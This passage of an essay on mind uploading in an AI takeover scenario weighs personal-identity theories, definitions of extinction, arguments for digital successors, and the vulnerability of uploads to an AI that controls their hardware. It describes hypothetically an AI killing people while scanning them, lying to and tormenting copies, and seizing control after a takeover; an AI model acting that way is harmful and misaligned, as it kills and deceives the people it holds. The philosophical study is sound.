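Biological theorists think a person survives only if their brain or living body does. If they are right, an AI that destroyed eight billion brains while scanning them killed eight billion people, even if the copies are doing well. Biological theories explain why someone with severe amnesia is still the same person, and DigiDave poses no problem for them, since a scan doesn't give anyone a second body. But they also imply that the copy's memories, plans and love for its children do nothing to keep the person alive. Philosophers argued about this long before uploading, using stories in which a person's mind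 moves to another body. Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading raises questions of identity no harder or easier than those stories do.

Psychological theorists think a person survives through continuity of memory, character and intention, with each mental state causing later ones in the right way. The connection can be indirect. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) describes a puzzle from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. An old man remembers his middle age, and in middle age he remembered his childhood, but he has since forgotten his childhood entirely. Few people would say the child had died, even though the old man no longer remembers being him.

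The same reasoning would apply to Moravec's uploads, who keep replacing parts of their own minds. Chalmers thinks it is reasonable to say that a person survives a complete overhaul if it happens one component at a time and each stage is continuous enough with the last. On this view, an upload could survive every change and end up with nothing in common with the original person.

Copying causes more trouble for psychological theories, because two people can be psychologically continuous with Dave but can't both be identical to him. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, which he called relation R, rather than identity. Suppose surgeons moved each half of Dave's brain into a new body, and each half kept his memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, Dave would have survived with it. (Surgeons sometimes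 remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and the patient is still considered to have survived.) When both halves survive, neither has a better claim to be Dave, so strictly speaking he no longer exists. Parfit thought it would be a mistake to fear this as we fear death, since each half has everything that would have counted as survival if it were the only one.

The philosopher Michael Cerullo keeps the idea of identity but holds that a mind can split into several descendants with equal claims to be the original. Wiley and Koene recommend this view. BioDave and DigiDave would both be continuations of Dave, though not the same person as each other. This view gives up the ordinary rule that two things identical to a third are identical to each other. It is also unclear what advantage it has over Parfit's, which already allows Dave to have what matters in two futures.

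Comparing a person to a book might make branching easier to accept. Two printed copies of a book are separate objects, or tokens, of a single type, the book itself. Wiley and Koene use this comparison, and *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the same distinction to defend branching. It rejects the philosopher David Lewis's rival proposal that two people had shared Dave's body until the split. If an AI made a thousand copies, Lewis would have to say that a thousand people had shared Dave's body since birth.

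In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading can preserve a person only if a mind is an abstract object, so that a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. But he thinks the leading theories of identity treat minds as particular things, so their supporters can't accept uploading, and he concludes that Chalmers's defence of it fails. If Goldwater is right, optimists about uploading have to accept that the minds an AI scans are abstract objects like novels, which is very strange because people can feel pain and novels can't.

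### One copy, a thousand copies and a file

The table applies these theories to a person whose brain the AI has destroyed.

| Theory | One running copy | A thousand running copies | A stored copy that nobody ever runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological continuity | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Psychological continuity, without branching | Survives | Not identical to any of them | No further life |
| Closest continuer | Survives | Survives only if one copy is closer than the rest | No further life |
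| Parfit | Has what matters | Has what matters a thousand times over | Nothing that matters continues |
| Branching identity | Survives | Survives as all of them | No further life |

Chalmers finds it uncomfortable to ask whether DigiDave, the digital copy, has the same rights as BioDave, the biological original, if both are survivors of Dave. What the AI owes each copy is harder to say when there are a thousand of them, who would all remember the same wedding and the same bank account.

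Copying also makes it harder to say when deleting a copy is killing someone. If the AI deletes one copy an hour after starting it, the other 999 still have everything except that hour. Someone who follows Parfit could regard this as a small loss, similar to forgetting an afternoon. If the copy has lived apart from the others for ten years, no other copy remembers those years, and deleting it looks much more like murder. Biological theorists think Dave died when the AI destroyed his brain, so they would not call either deletion Dave's death, but they could still think the AI had killed someone.

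The theories come closest to agreeing about a stored copy that nobody runs. Optimists about uploading can compare a stored person to someone in a long coma, but a person who never wakes from a coma has no further experiences, just like a person who has died. If people are types, like books, Dave might still exist in some sense while his file is stored. But he would exist in that sense even if the AI deleted the file, so this kind of survival offers little to hope for.

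Whether the victims in *AI 2027* have died depends partly on what happens after the story ends. A psychological theorist can say they were only interrupted if Consensus-1 eventually runs the scans faithfully. If it never does, even the most optimistic theorist has little reason to think they survived.

If an AI kept the original brains, more people might count as having survived, and on more theories of personal identity. Chalmers thinks it natural to see a reactivated brain as the original person waking from a coma, and even someone who holds a biological theory could agree. If an AI made several uploads from a preserved brain and later revived the brain, an optimist about uploading could say that the person had split, while a pessimist could say that only the revived brain was the original. The brain could not be revived this way if it had been sliced for a microscope.

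Chalmers also considers people who left only records. A superintelligence might rebuild something close to Einstein's mind from his writings, recordings and other surviving records. An optimist could see this as Einstein waking up, while a pessimist would see it as a copy at best. The optimist's case is weaker here than with a good scan, because the AI would have to invent whatever the records left out, and the invented memories wouldn't come from Einstein's life.

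### Whether gradual replacement is safer

In Moravec's thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a patient's brain layer by layer while the patient stays awake. Many people find this less alarming than a scan that destroys the brain all at once. Chalmers bases his case for optimism on a similar procedure, in which 1 percent of a patient named Dave's brain is replaced with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months.

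1. After each month's operation, the patient is the same person as the month before.
2. If that is true of every month, the patient at the end is Dave.
3. So the fully electronic patient is Dave.

A pessimist can reply that Dave survives each operation to a slightly smaller degree, so the surgeon slowly kills him. Chalmers answers that our brains replace their matter all the time, and if gradual replacement is fatal, ordinary life might be killing us too. He adds that Dave could stay conscious throughout. If no single replacement interrupts his stream of consciousness, a single stream continues from beginning to end, which Chalmers takes as extremely strong evidence that the same person has survived.

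The surgeon could then work faster. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours, minutes, or seconds. In the extreme case, the surgeon replaces the whole brain at once, which is very close to destructive scanning. So this argument implies that Dave survives as DigiDave, while the argument from the harmless scan implies that DigiDave is someone else.

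The harmless-scan argument against survival and the gradual-replacement argument for it can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer the first by saying, with Parfit, that Dave survives as both the original and the copy. He thinks a pessimist should answer the second by saying that Dave's survival depends on the half-replaced brains along the way. Similarly, a ship whose owner replaces one plank at a time is still the same ship, but an exact duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers instinctively leans towards optimism, though he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is confident only that gradual uploading is the safest kind.

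Wiley and Koene think that replacing a brain's neurons gradually is no safer than scanning the brain and building a copy. They assume that both methods work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They compare each method with a third, in which tiny devices learn what every neuron does and then replace all the neurons at once.

Their first argument is about distance. In scan-and-copy, the new brain might be a few metres from the old one. But even a device that replaces a neuron in place can't occupy exactly the same space, so the neuron's function still moves 10 to 100 microns. Over 86 billion neurons, these moves add up to roughly 860 to 8,600 kilometres. Anyone who thinks Dave survives the short moves but not the long one has to find a distance at which he starts to die, or explain how a brain two metres away could be 30 percent Dave and 70 percent a stranger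 when it is physically the same as one built closer.

The speed of gradual replacement raises the same problem. Replacing a brain in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day means replacing about a million. Wiley and Koene see no reason why Dave should survive at one speed and die at a slightly higher one when no measurement of the finished brain could reveal the difference. They conclude that people should accept both gradual replacement and scanning as survival or reject both, and they recommend accepting both. They add that gradual replacement could leave the old neurons alive and working, so it can produce both a DigiDave and a BioDave, as scanning can.

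Wiley and Koene's argument is good against anyone who thinks that a few metres or a few hours matter in themselves, but weaker against Chalmers's pessimist, who thinks a thing's history helps to determine what it is. An atom-for-atom forgery of a painting, for example, is still a forgery even if no test of the canvas could expose it. Wiley and Koene reply that we shouldn't believe in undetectable differences without a reason. But if we apply that rule consistently, we might also stop believing that there is any further fact about whether the finished brain is really Dave, which would support Parfit's view more than the claim that Dave survives.

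The dispute over gradual uploading matters only if the AI scans people while they are alive. Gradual uploading replaces a working brain cell by cell, which is impossible once someone has died. Those who believe a person can survive only this kind of uploading would therefore have to count everyone in the *AI 2027* archive as dead.

### Agar's wager

Someone who can't settle these questions might still have to decide whether to upload. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) treats the decision as a bet. It contrasts the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects uploads to think and to be the people they came from, with Searle, who held that no program can think. Agar worried that the upload would have no conscious thoughts, but his table of outcomes also applies if the upload is conscious and is someone else.

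| | The upload is you | The upload is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **You refuse** | You live a long life in your body and miss the greatest enhancements | You live the same long life and avoid death |
| **You upload and your brain is destroyed** | You live, with far greater powers | You die |

Suppose a long life in your body is worth 1, death is worth 0 and a successful upload is worth *V*, and let *p* be the chance that the upload is someone else. Uploading is worth (1 − *p*)*V* on average, so it is the better bet only if *V* is greater than 1/(1 − *p*). Agar thinks that even people who are 80 percent confident in uploading should refuse. For them *p* is 0.2, so refusing is the better bet only if *V* is less than 1.25.

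That is a demanding claim, because uploading might offer thousands of extra years and enormous intelligence. Agar argues that such gains are worth less to us than they sound. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. He expects medicine to give people very long and healthy lives before anyone can upload, so those who refused would still have most of what they want. Radical enhancement could also change what people care about, and a parent might dread ceasing to care about their children as much as losing the ability to protect them.

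Neil Levy objects in *Searle's Wager* that we can't live by a rule against doing anything that might kill us, because too many ordinary actions carry that risk. He also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes. The first objection works against anyone who would refuse uploading at any risk, but Agar concedes in his 2011 article that a tiny risk might be worth taking. The two therefore disagree mainly about how large *p* is and how much better an uploaded life would be.

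If the alternative is certain death, refusing is worth 0 in both columns, and uploading is better for any *p* below 1, as long as the uploaded life would be worth living. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness. Suppose a successful upload is worth 2 and a long healthy life is worth 1. A person with that whole life ahead should upload only if the chance that it is fatal is below 50 percent, while someone with a fiftieth of it left should accept a risk of up to 99 percent.

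An AI that is about to make the Earth uninhabitable would put everyone in the position of the dying patient. But it could also do terrible things to the uploads, so death would no longer be the worst outcome. If death is worth 0, a good uploaded life 1 and a terrible one −5, a selfish person facing certain death should refuse to be uploaded whenever the chance of a terrible life is above one in six. This threshold doesn't depend on *p*, because a selfish person gets nothing from either choice if the upload is someone else. An unselfish person would have a further reason to refuse, because the upload could suffer even if it were someone else.

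### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked whether replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 54 percent of the 1,016 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards "death", 27 percent accepted or leaned towards "survival", and 19 percent gave another answer. These figures exclude 99 people who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it.

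The question didn't ask respondents to assume that the emulation would be conscious, so some may have chosen death only because they doubted it would be. In the same survey, 67 percent leaned towards the view that the system in Searle's Chinese room, which produces fluent Chinese by following rules, doesn't understand the language. The 54 percent figure for death is therefore a poor measure of how many think a conscious upload would be a different person.

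Teletransportation avoids this problem, because the machine destroys a person and builds an exact biological duplicate out of new matter. Chalmers reports that of the 931 philosophers in the 2009 version of the survey, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death. Supporters of a psychological theory favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, and supporters of a biological theory favoured death by 70 percent to 12. The two surveys covered different groups of philosophers, but the contrast suggests some pessimism about uploading comes from doubts about computers.

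Someone with no view of their own might treat the 2020 answers as odds of about two to one that uploading is fatal. In Agar's wager, a successful upload would then have to be worth three times as much as a long life in the body to justify the risk. Many philosophers might not value it that highly, since only 45 percent said they would choose immortality and 41 percent said they wouldn't.

### How AI risk researchers count the dead

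In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt bases his count of deaths on whether people agree to uploading or would accept it on reflection, which lets him avoid choosing a theory of identity. If an AI uploads someone without consent, he counts that person as dead even if their only objection is that they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. He also counts people as dead if an AI turns them into extremely different people without their informed consent, for instance by giving them wildly different preferences. He doesn't count people who knowingly choose to become very inhuman beings towards extinction.

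Judging whether people survive copying by their own beliefs about survival is a sensible way to estimate how many would suffer something they regard as death, but it gives odd answers as a theory of survival. An AI could scan two sisters in the same way and run both copies on the same machine, yet one sister would be dead and the other alive because they held different beliefs about survival. The copies would also be poor judges of whether the originals had survived, because each would remember being the original and feel as if it had survived even if it had not.

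Agar's wager creates a problem even if a choice under such pressure is free. If the AI will otherwise let everyone die, a person who thinks uploading is 99 percent likely to be fatal still has good reason to agree to it. Everyone might consent on those terms while expecting to die, and Greenblatt's count would still be zero.

Soares relies on ordinary usage instead. Under his Twitter name, So8res, he replied to the suggestion that AIs might make backups of people and sell them to aliens. He expected most versions of this to involve "a step most people would call 'death'". He admitted that the traditional concept of death becomes unreliable here, and asked what we should say if the AI sold several copies of you, if your copy first ran in an alien zoo billions of years later, or if the aliens distorted your mind before restoring it. He called the subject a tangent and didn't think the possibility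 deserved a caveat in explanations of the basic danger of AI.

He may be right about what most people would say, at least when an AI kills someone before scanning them, but this is less certain for uploading in general. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports research suggesting that people think very little is required for a person to survive. Uploading might meet those requirements more easily than it would meet the requirements of most philosophers' theories.

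The theories also give different answers to Soares's three questions. Selling several copies is a problem for anyone who thinks survival requires identity, but not for Parfit or Cerullo. A delay of billions of years makes no difference to a psychological theorist who accepts that people survive comas. Distortion is the most serious threat. If the aliens changed enough of a person's memories and character at once, even someone who thinks people normally survive uploading could conclude that this person had died.

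## Whether a world of copies counts as a catastrophe

Suppose an AI kills everyone without warning, scans their brains and stores the data. A thousand years later, it runs digital copies of all eight billion people, and each copy behaves as the original person would have. No human bodies exist by then. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether humanity has gone extinct and whether this is an existential catastrophe, because they define both terms differently.

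Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe, without mentioning bodies, as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. The copies would be intelligent life from Earth, and arguably so would the AI, so an AI takeover would hardly ever cause extinction in this sense. Whether the takeover destroyed the potential for a good future would depend on how the AI used everything else it controlled.

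If the AI filled the reachable universe with something worthless, that would be an existential catastrophe however well it treated the copies. This would be true even if the AI spared the Earth and people kept their bodies, because they would have perhaps a billionth of the resources they might have had. If the AI instead let the copies settle other galaxies and live as they liked, the murder of eight billion people might not count as an existential catastrophe.

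### Who "us" refers to

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli observes that people who warn that AI could kill us all rarely explain who they mean by "us". Hilary Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, but she wouldn't worry if our descendants merely evolved into another species. Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity. Herman Cappelen and his co-authors say that humanity fails to survive if it loses its autonomy, so they could count a population of copies at an AI's mercy as a failure to survive, even if the copies were happy.

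Sauchelli compares two theories of what we are. Animalists think each of us is a living organism, while supporters of the psychological approach think each of us is a mind. An animalist can count biological species that descend from ours as "us", but not uploads. Sauchelli tests animalism with a milder case, in which a ruined environment forces people to replace everything except their nervous systems with artificial parts. The animalist has to call this extinction, even if everyone later returns to a biological body. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and thinks they should stop describing the danger as one to *Homo sapiens*.

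On the psychological approach, the answer depends on what kinds of system can have minds like ours. The copies could be some of us if functionalism is true, and so could an AI that was never human, but neither could be if our kind of mind needs living tissue. Sauchelli leans towards excluding today's kinds of AI because of doubts that a digital system could have our kind of consciousness. If continuous memory is what keeps us in existence, an AI could also end humanity by breaking everyone's chain of memories while leaving their bodies unharmed, a danger that animalists would miss.

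Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that human bodies are the ones achieving things. Sauchelli objects that she needs a stronger reason why kinship with beings that have human bodies should matter. But most people can't give a deeper reason for caring more about their own children than about a stranger's, and they don't feel they need one.

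In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher and historian Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving successors. The table shows how Bostrom's definition, Torres's two terms and the two theories compared by Sauchelli apply to the case of the murdered and copied population.

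| Definition of extinction | While the scans are stored | Once the copies are running |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: no intelligent life from Earth | Not extinct, if the AI counts | Not extinct |
| Torres: terminal extinction | Extinct | Extinct |
| Torres: final extinction | Extinct, unless the AI counts as a successor | Not extinct, if the copies count as successors |
| Animalism | Extinct | Extinct |
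| Psychological approach, with functionalism | Nobody exists, but people could return | Not extinct |
| Psychological approach, if minds need living tissue | Extinct | Extinct |

For a functionalist who thinks we are minds, humanity would disappear for a thousand years and then come back. We normally think of extinction as permanent, but only because nobody has yet revived a species that had completely died out. If the AI never ran the scans, humanity would never come back, and every definition in the table except Bostrom's would count it as extinct. Bostrom would probably still call the result an existential catastrophe because of what the AI did with the future.

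### How people died and what the world lost

Torres also separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some philosophers think only the process matters, and Torres mostly agrees. On this view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. If an AI murdered eight billion people, that would be horrific, but the absence of human bodies afterward would not make it worse. Running the copies later would make up for part of the harm only if the victims had survived as copies. If everyone had freely chosen Moravec's operation and survived it, the end of human bodies would not be bad.

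Others think being extinct is a further loss, because there would be no more happiness, art or science, and nobody to finish what earlier generations began. They would regret even a voluntary extinction. But copies could prevent many of these losses if they were kept running, since they could write music and finish the physics that the originals started. The philosopher Günther Anders also feared that extinction would impose a "second death" on everyone who had already died, because it would be as if they had never lived. Copies would remember the dead, so they might prevent this too.

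Many people who emphasise further losses are longtermists, who care greatly about how many good lives the future could hold. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity kept a stable population for ten million years, there could be 500 trillion more people. Bostrom's estimate for a civilisation that spreads through space is at least 10<sup>58</sup> people, nearly all of them digital minds without human bodies. Extinction seems worst to longtermists when they use this larger estimate. In their view, eight billion copies could therefore save nearly all of what was at stake if they were free to multiply, but almost none of it if they were confined to one datacentre.

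People who would welcome human extinction also have reasons to object to a world of copies. David Benatar thinks it would be better if humans didn't exist, because existence always brings suffering, but he wants people to die out by having no more children and opposes killing them. An AI that killed everyone and then ran copies of their minds would do the killing he opposes, and the copies would still suffer.

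### The case for digital successors

Moravec hoped that machines would inherit human culture, and some people in the technology industry still hope for something similar. According to a Business Insider report that Scott Alexander cites, Google co-founder Larry Page argued about this with Elon Musk at Musk's 2015 birthday party. Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Torres quotes Page as calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and saying that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

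Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, wants people to build what he calls a Worthy Successor, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it control the government and decide the future of life. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion. He said researchers from all the top Western AI laboratories attended.

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a more careful argument, which Torres also quotes.

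1. Resources are limited, and whatever supports a human could support artificial creatures instead.
2. At some point, the artificial creatures would have better lives than the humans.
3. Someone who wanted to do the most good would then choose to have artificial children.
4. So people should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures.

Shiller's argument concerns which children to have, so it doesn't justify an AI killing anyone. It also depends on artificial creatures having lives that matter. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thinks even AIs with goals unlike ours may matter about as much as humans do. He reasons that if consciousness is physical, AIs will probably be conscious, and that training on human data will give them a lot in common with us. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) examine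 the troubling possibility that, if such minds matter, the combined interests of enough AIs might outweigh those of humans.

Even if digital minds could get far more happiness from the same resources than people can, it wouldn't follow that humans should disappear. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) considers this case and suggests giving the digital minds 99.99 percent of all resources and humans the rest. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary people might find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because the total would be so large.

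That is a strong answer to Shiller. On Greenblatt's figures, 0.01 percent is about 100,000 times what an AI would lose by sparing the whole Earth. Shiller's argument works best when resources are scarce, as they might be if the digital minds never left the planet. If they could use other stars, they would gain almost nothing by replacing us.

### The charge of eugenics

Torres calls the wish for digital successors "digital eugenics". The eugenicists of the last century wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, and Torres thinks people who want digital beings to replace our species are even more radical. Torres applies the label both to people who hope to upload themselves and to people who want to build separate AIs to take over. Torres doesn't apply it to the investor Peter Thiel, who wants to transform his body radically but says he would rather keep it than become a program.

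Torres also accuses these people of disguising what they want. If "humanity" includes whatever replaces us, someone can sincerely promise to prevent human extinction while working to end *Homo sapiens*, and listeners who assume that humanity means our species will think they agree. This is a fair warning, because a world with only digital copies would count as human extinction under the narrow definition but not under the broad one. But people can use a broad definition without trying to mislead anyone. Sauchelli thinks one may be preferable over a very long time span, and suspects that at least some people in the debate wouldn't call it extinction if our descendants evolved into a new species that still understood our culture and spoke some of our languages.

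The comparison with eugenics fits best where someone would impose the replacement on others, since historical eugenicists claimed the right to decide who else could have children. It fits much less well where a person pays to have their own brain uploaded. Torres includes Eliezer Yudkowsky among the pro-extinctionists because he once said he would trade humanity for caring, joyful superintelligences. But he said this only about a case where sacrificing humanity would reliably produce them and nothing else would, and he is one of the leading campaigners against building superintelligence now.

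Erik Hoel objects to digital successors on different grounds in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. His basic moral principle is that the future's worth depends on whether it is recognisably human, because we can't judge what is good or bad for beings too unlike us. He asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that could copy itself without limit. Uploads would pass his test at first, while they still had our memories and affections. They might fail it after a few centuries of copying and editing themselves, but so might people who kept their bodies and changed their brains.

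### Alexander's conditions

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, takes a position between Page's and Musk's in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He could accept a future in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly and make art we wouldn't understand, while humans stay on Earth or die out by choice. He rejects a future in which an unconscious AI turns everything into paperclips, including every record of human history.

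Most outcomes would fall somewhere between these stories, so he lists what would make a successor more acceptable. It should be conscious and consist of distinct individuals. It should also care about things such as art and philosophy for their own sake, which an AI built for a single narrow goal might not. He doubts that humans will share in AI's future by merging with it. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing.

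He would be uneasy even about a successor that met all these conditions. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens may be wiser than us and have hopes and dreams, but he thinks even Page would want humans to fight back. He says calling this prejudice would be like accusing Native Americans of racism for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that beings who ignore those rights are less superior than they think.

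If copies are conscious, they would meet most of Alexander's conditions more easily than an unfamiliar AI would. They would start out as separate people with a love of music and old arguments about God. But if an AI killed the originals to make them, it would have done what the alien fleet planned to do. Alexander objects to such killing because it violates rights, so the quality of the successors can't excuse it.

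### Continuing people and coming after them

If the optimists about survival are right, an upload might continue a particular person's life, whereas a new AI can only be a successor to people. Someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible may not care about this difference, but it matters a great deal to a woman who wants to see her daughter again or finish her novel. She could do both if she and her daughter survived as uploads, but not if new AIs replaced them, however brilliant those AIs were.

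A copy's connection to the original person also makes some obligations easier to understand. If a copy of a man is that man, he can still claim his savings and hold people to promises they made him. Even if the copy is a new person with the dead man's memories, he may be the best person to carry out the dead man's wishes. An AI does not gain a similar connection to people merely by coming after them.

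But in most versions of the scenario, the AI, rather than the copies, would be humanity's successor in Page's or Faggella's sense, since it would control the resources and decide what happened next. The copies would be its wards or its property, so even someone who approved of uploading could object to the AI being in charge.

Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, other things being equal. If they are right, an AI that wanted to maximise happiness might find the person who is easiest to please and run eight billion copies of them. *Replication Ethics* (2017) questions whether several emulations of one brain should count so heavily, even assuming that they are conscious and preserve the identity of the original. It connects this question to the value people place on diversity when they think about other species. Most of us would consider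 it worse to lose the last thousand tigers than a thousand of the world's house cats. Someone who values human diversity in the same way could regard a world of eight billion identical, happy people as a catastrophe, even if its total happiness were higher than ours.

### What the owner of the hardware can do

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the moral problems that emulations would raise. In a passage that Chomanski (2022) quotes in *Sims and Vulnerability*, Sandberg warns that anyone with access to the computer could erase an emulation or change its mental states. Its survival would depend on hardware it might not control, and someone could copy it illegally without its knowledge. Gizmodo, reporting on his work, adds that an upload that ran too slowly could not keep up a conversation with anyone outside the computer.

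Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. You are vulnerable to someone if you need something in order to flourish, only they can provide it, and they are free to withhold it. The danger shrinks if you have other suppliers, need the thing less, or can hold the supplier to rules. An upload in the scenario has none of these protections, because it needs electricity and memory for everything it does, one AI supplies both, and no court can give that AI orders. Small children depend on adults almost as completely until they grow up, but an adult upload might stay this dependent forever.

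The AI would also control everything the upload saw and heard. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, describes the manager of a simulated world as having "godlike powers" over the minds inside it. The manager could adjust their personalities, send disasters, bring back the dead or return to an earlier save point. The paper concludes that such a manager would have the obligations of a god. The AI could also easily lie to an upload, telling her that the year was 2030 and that her family was safe in the next town, and she would have no independent way to check.

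Backups make some of these powers seem less serious. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson suggests that deleting an emulation while other copies exist is at worst like damaging property, because someone can restore it. He conjectures that physics may prevent anyone from copying a biological brain this way, which would make killing a person a different kind of act. The comparison to property may be reasonable for a painless deletion soon after copying, but a backup can't undo pain that someone has already felt. Backups could even make abuse easier, since the abuser could restore the victim to a state with no memory of it and no visible injury.

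Bostrom and Shulman write that digital minds could be "helplessly and invisibly created, imprisoned, severely mistreated" inside a single computer. They also note that exact copies allow experiments on persuasion. An AI could try thousands of ways to frighten or convert one copy of a person, then use whatever worked on the others.

Copies who governed themselves would still be in danger from rivals, who would have more to gain from attacking them than from massacring humans. An army that massacres a human population destroys a workforce it might have wanted, but an attacker who replaced a population of digital minds could keep using their computers.

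### Why some people would prefer extinction

Death limits how much a person with a body can suffer. An AI could remove that limit by restoring an upload whenever it broke down or tried to end its life. The AI could also increase the suffering by speeding up the upload and copying it. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a person would experience about 2.7 years of agony in one day, and a million copies would experience about 2.7 million years in total.

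Writers on the subject call the possibility of suffering on this scale an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Those who consider it worse than extinction reason that a lifeless universe contains nothing good but also no one in pain. How bad a world of copies would have to be to be worse than an empty one depends on how they weigh suffering against happiness. If one miserable life cancels out the value of *w* good ones, the world of copies is worse when more than 1/(1 + *w*) of its lives are miserable.

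| Good lives needed to make up for one miserable life | Share of miserable copies that makes the world worse than nothing | Number out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50 percent | 4 billion |
| 99 | More than 1 percent | 80 million |
| 9,999 | More than 0.01 percent | 800,000 |

Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would prefer extinction to a world with even one tortured copy. Bostrom and Shulman want to put great weight on reducing severe suffering, but they don't rank captivity below extinction. They also oppose making minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist, because a maker could design a mind to consent to its own misery.

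The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go further and ban research on artificial consciousness. Chomanski explains that such proposals arise from the worry that researchers could accidentally create enormous suffering without noticing, because they can't tell when a system becomes conscious. A superintelligence might also fail to notice, or might notice and not care. It could cause the suffering without being cruel, either while running experiments or by leaving a fault in the copies unfixed to save computing time.

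This is a reason to fear running copies that an AI keeps for its own purposes, but it doesn't show that most copies would suffer. An AI indifferent to people has no particular reason to make their copies miserable, and one that cares even slightly could probably keep the copies comfortable with very little of its resources. The argument for preferring extinction depends on how terrible the worst outcomes would be, so even people who consider those outcomes unlikely may take it seriously.

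### Proposed protections

Sandberg suggests giving uploads strict privacy and legal ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips might help enforce this. For animals, he proposes a principle of analogy. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* gives his example that if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching an emulated mouse's tail. An AI that kept copies of other species, as the one in *AI 2027* might, would need a rule like this.

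Bostrom and Shulman propose inspecting private computers, which could threaten the privacy that Sandberg wants to protect. Their solution is a digital inspector that can look at everything, report only whether a crime is taking place, and then erase its memories. Everyone could read the inspector's code to check how it worked. They would also let earlier saved versions of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. If an owner edited an upload to love her job, for example, an earlier version of her could veto the change. Consent alone wouldn't be enough, because an unusually compliant person could be copied to create a huge population of exploited workers.

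Chomanski doubts that official protection would work well, because inspectors and regulators would be as selfish and ignorant as everyone else. He points to research that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and to doubts about how well ethics boards protect people in experiments. He would rather let uploads earn money and hire competing protection agencies, or move between countries that compete for their taxes. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated uploads, since each would be a potential customer. Animal uploads couldn't hire anyone, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

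His plan would suit Hanson's economy, where uploads do valuable work and many companies own computers. It would be much less useful if other AI could do the same work for less, since the uploads would have nothing to pay with. It would fail if one AI owned every computer, because there would be no competing agency or country to turn to.

Openness might help prevent control by so few people. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour developing brain emulation with open methods and free software, but only if people can secure the computers that emulations run on. If computers are bound to be insecure, openness could put emulations in greater danger.

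Almost all these protections assume that courts, customers or voters have some power over whoever owns the hardware. After a takeover, nobody would have that power over the AI. Bostrom and Shulman's most relevant idea for that situation is a "treaty bot", an AI designed to enforce a permanent agreement. It could, for example, protect a minority's rights after the minority had lost the means to defend itself. If two sides distrust each other, they could build the bot together, or the less capable side could design it and the more capable side could inspect it. Humans negotiating with a superintelligence would have to design the bot themselves, since they probably couldn't spot a flaw hidden by the superintelligence. But a bot simple enough for people to design might be too weak to restrain the AI.

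## How likely researchers think it is

There seems to be no published estimate of how likely a superintelligence is to copy human minds and leave no human bodies. Researchers have estimated parts of this scenario, under different assumptions. Some assume that an AI takeover has already happened. Others estimate the chance of a takeover, or the arrival of conscious computers that might be unrelated to human brains.

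People often quote such numbers as "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, without saying what they count as doom. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* had assumed that people on the site generally put the chance of misaligned AI killing literally everyone above 90 percent. After seeing the comments, the reader no longer knew whether P(doom) referred to misaligned AI, everyone dying or bad outcomes in general.

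### Deaths after a takeover

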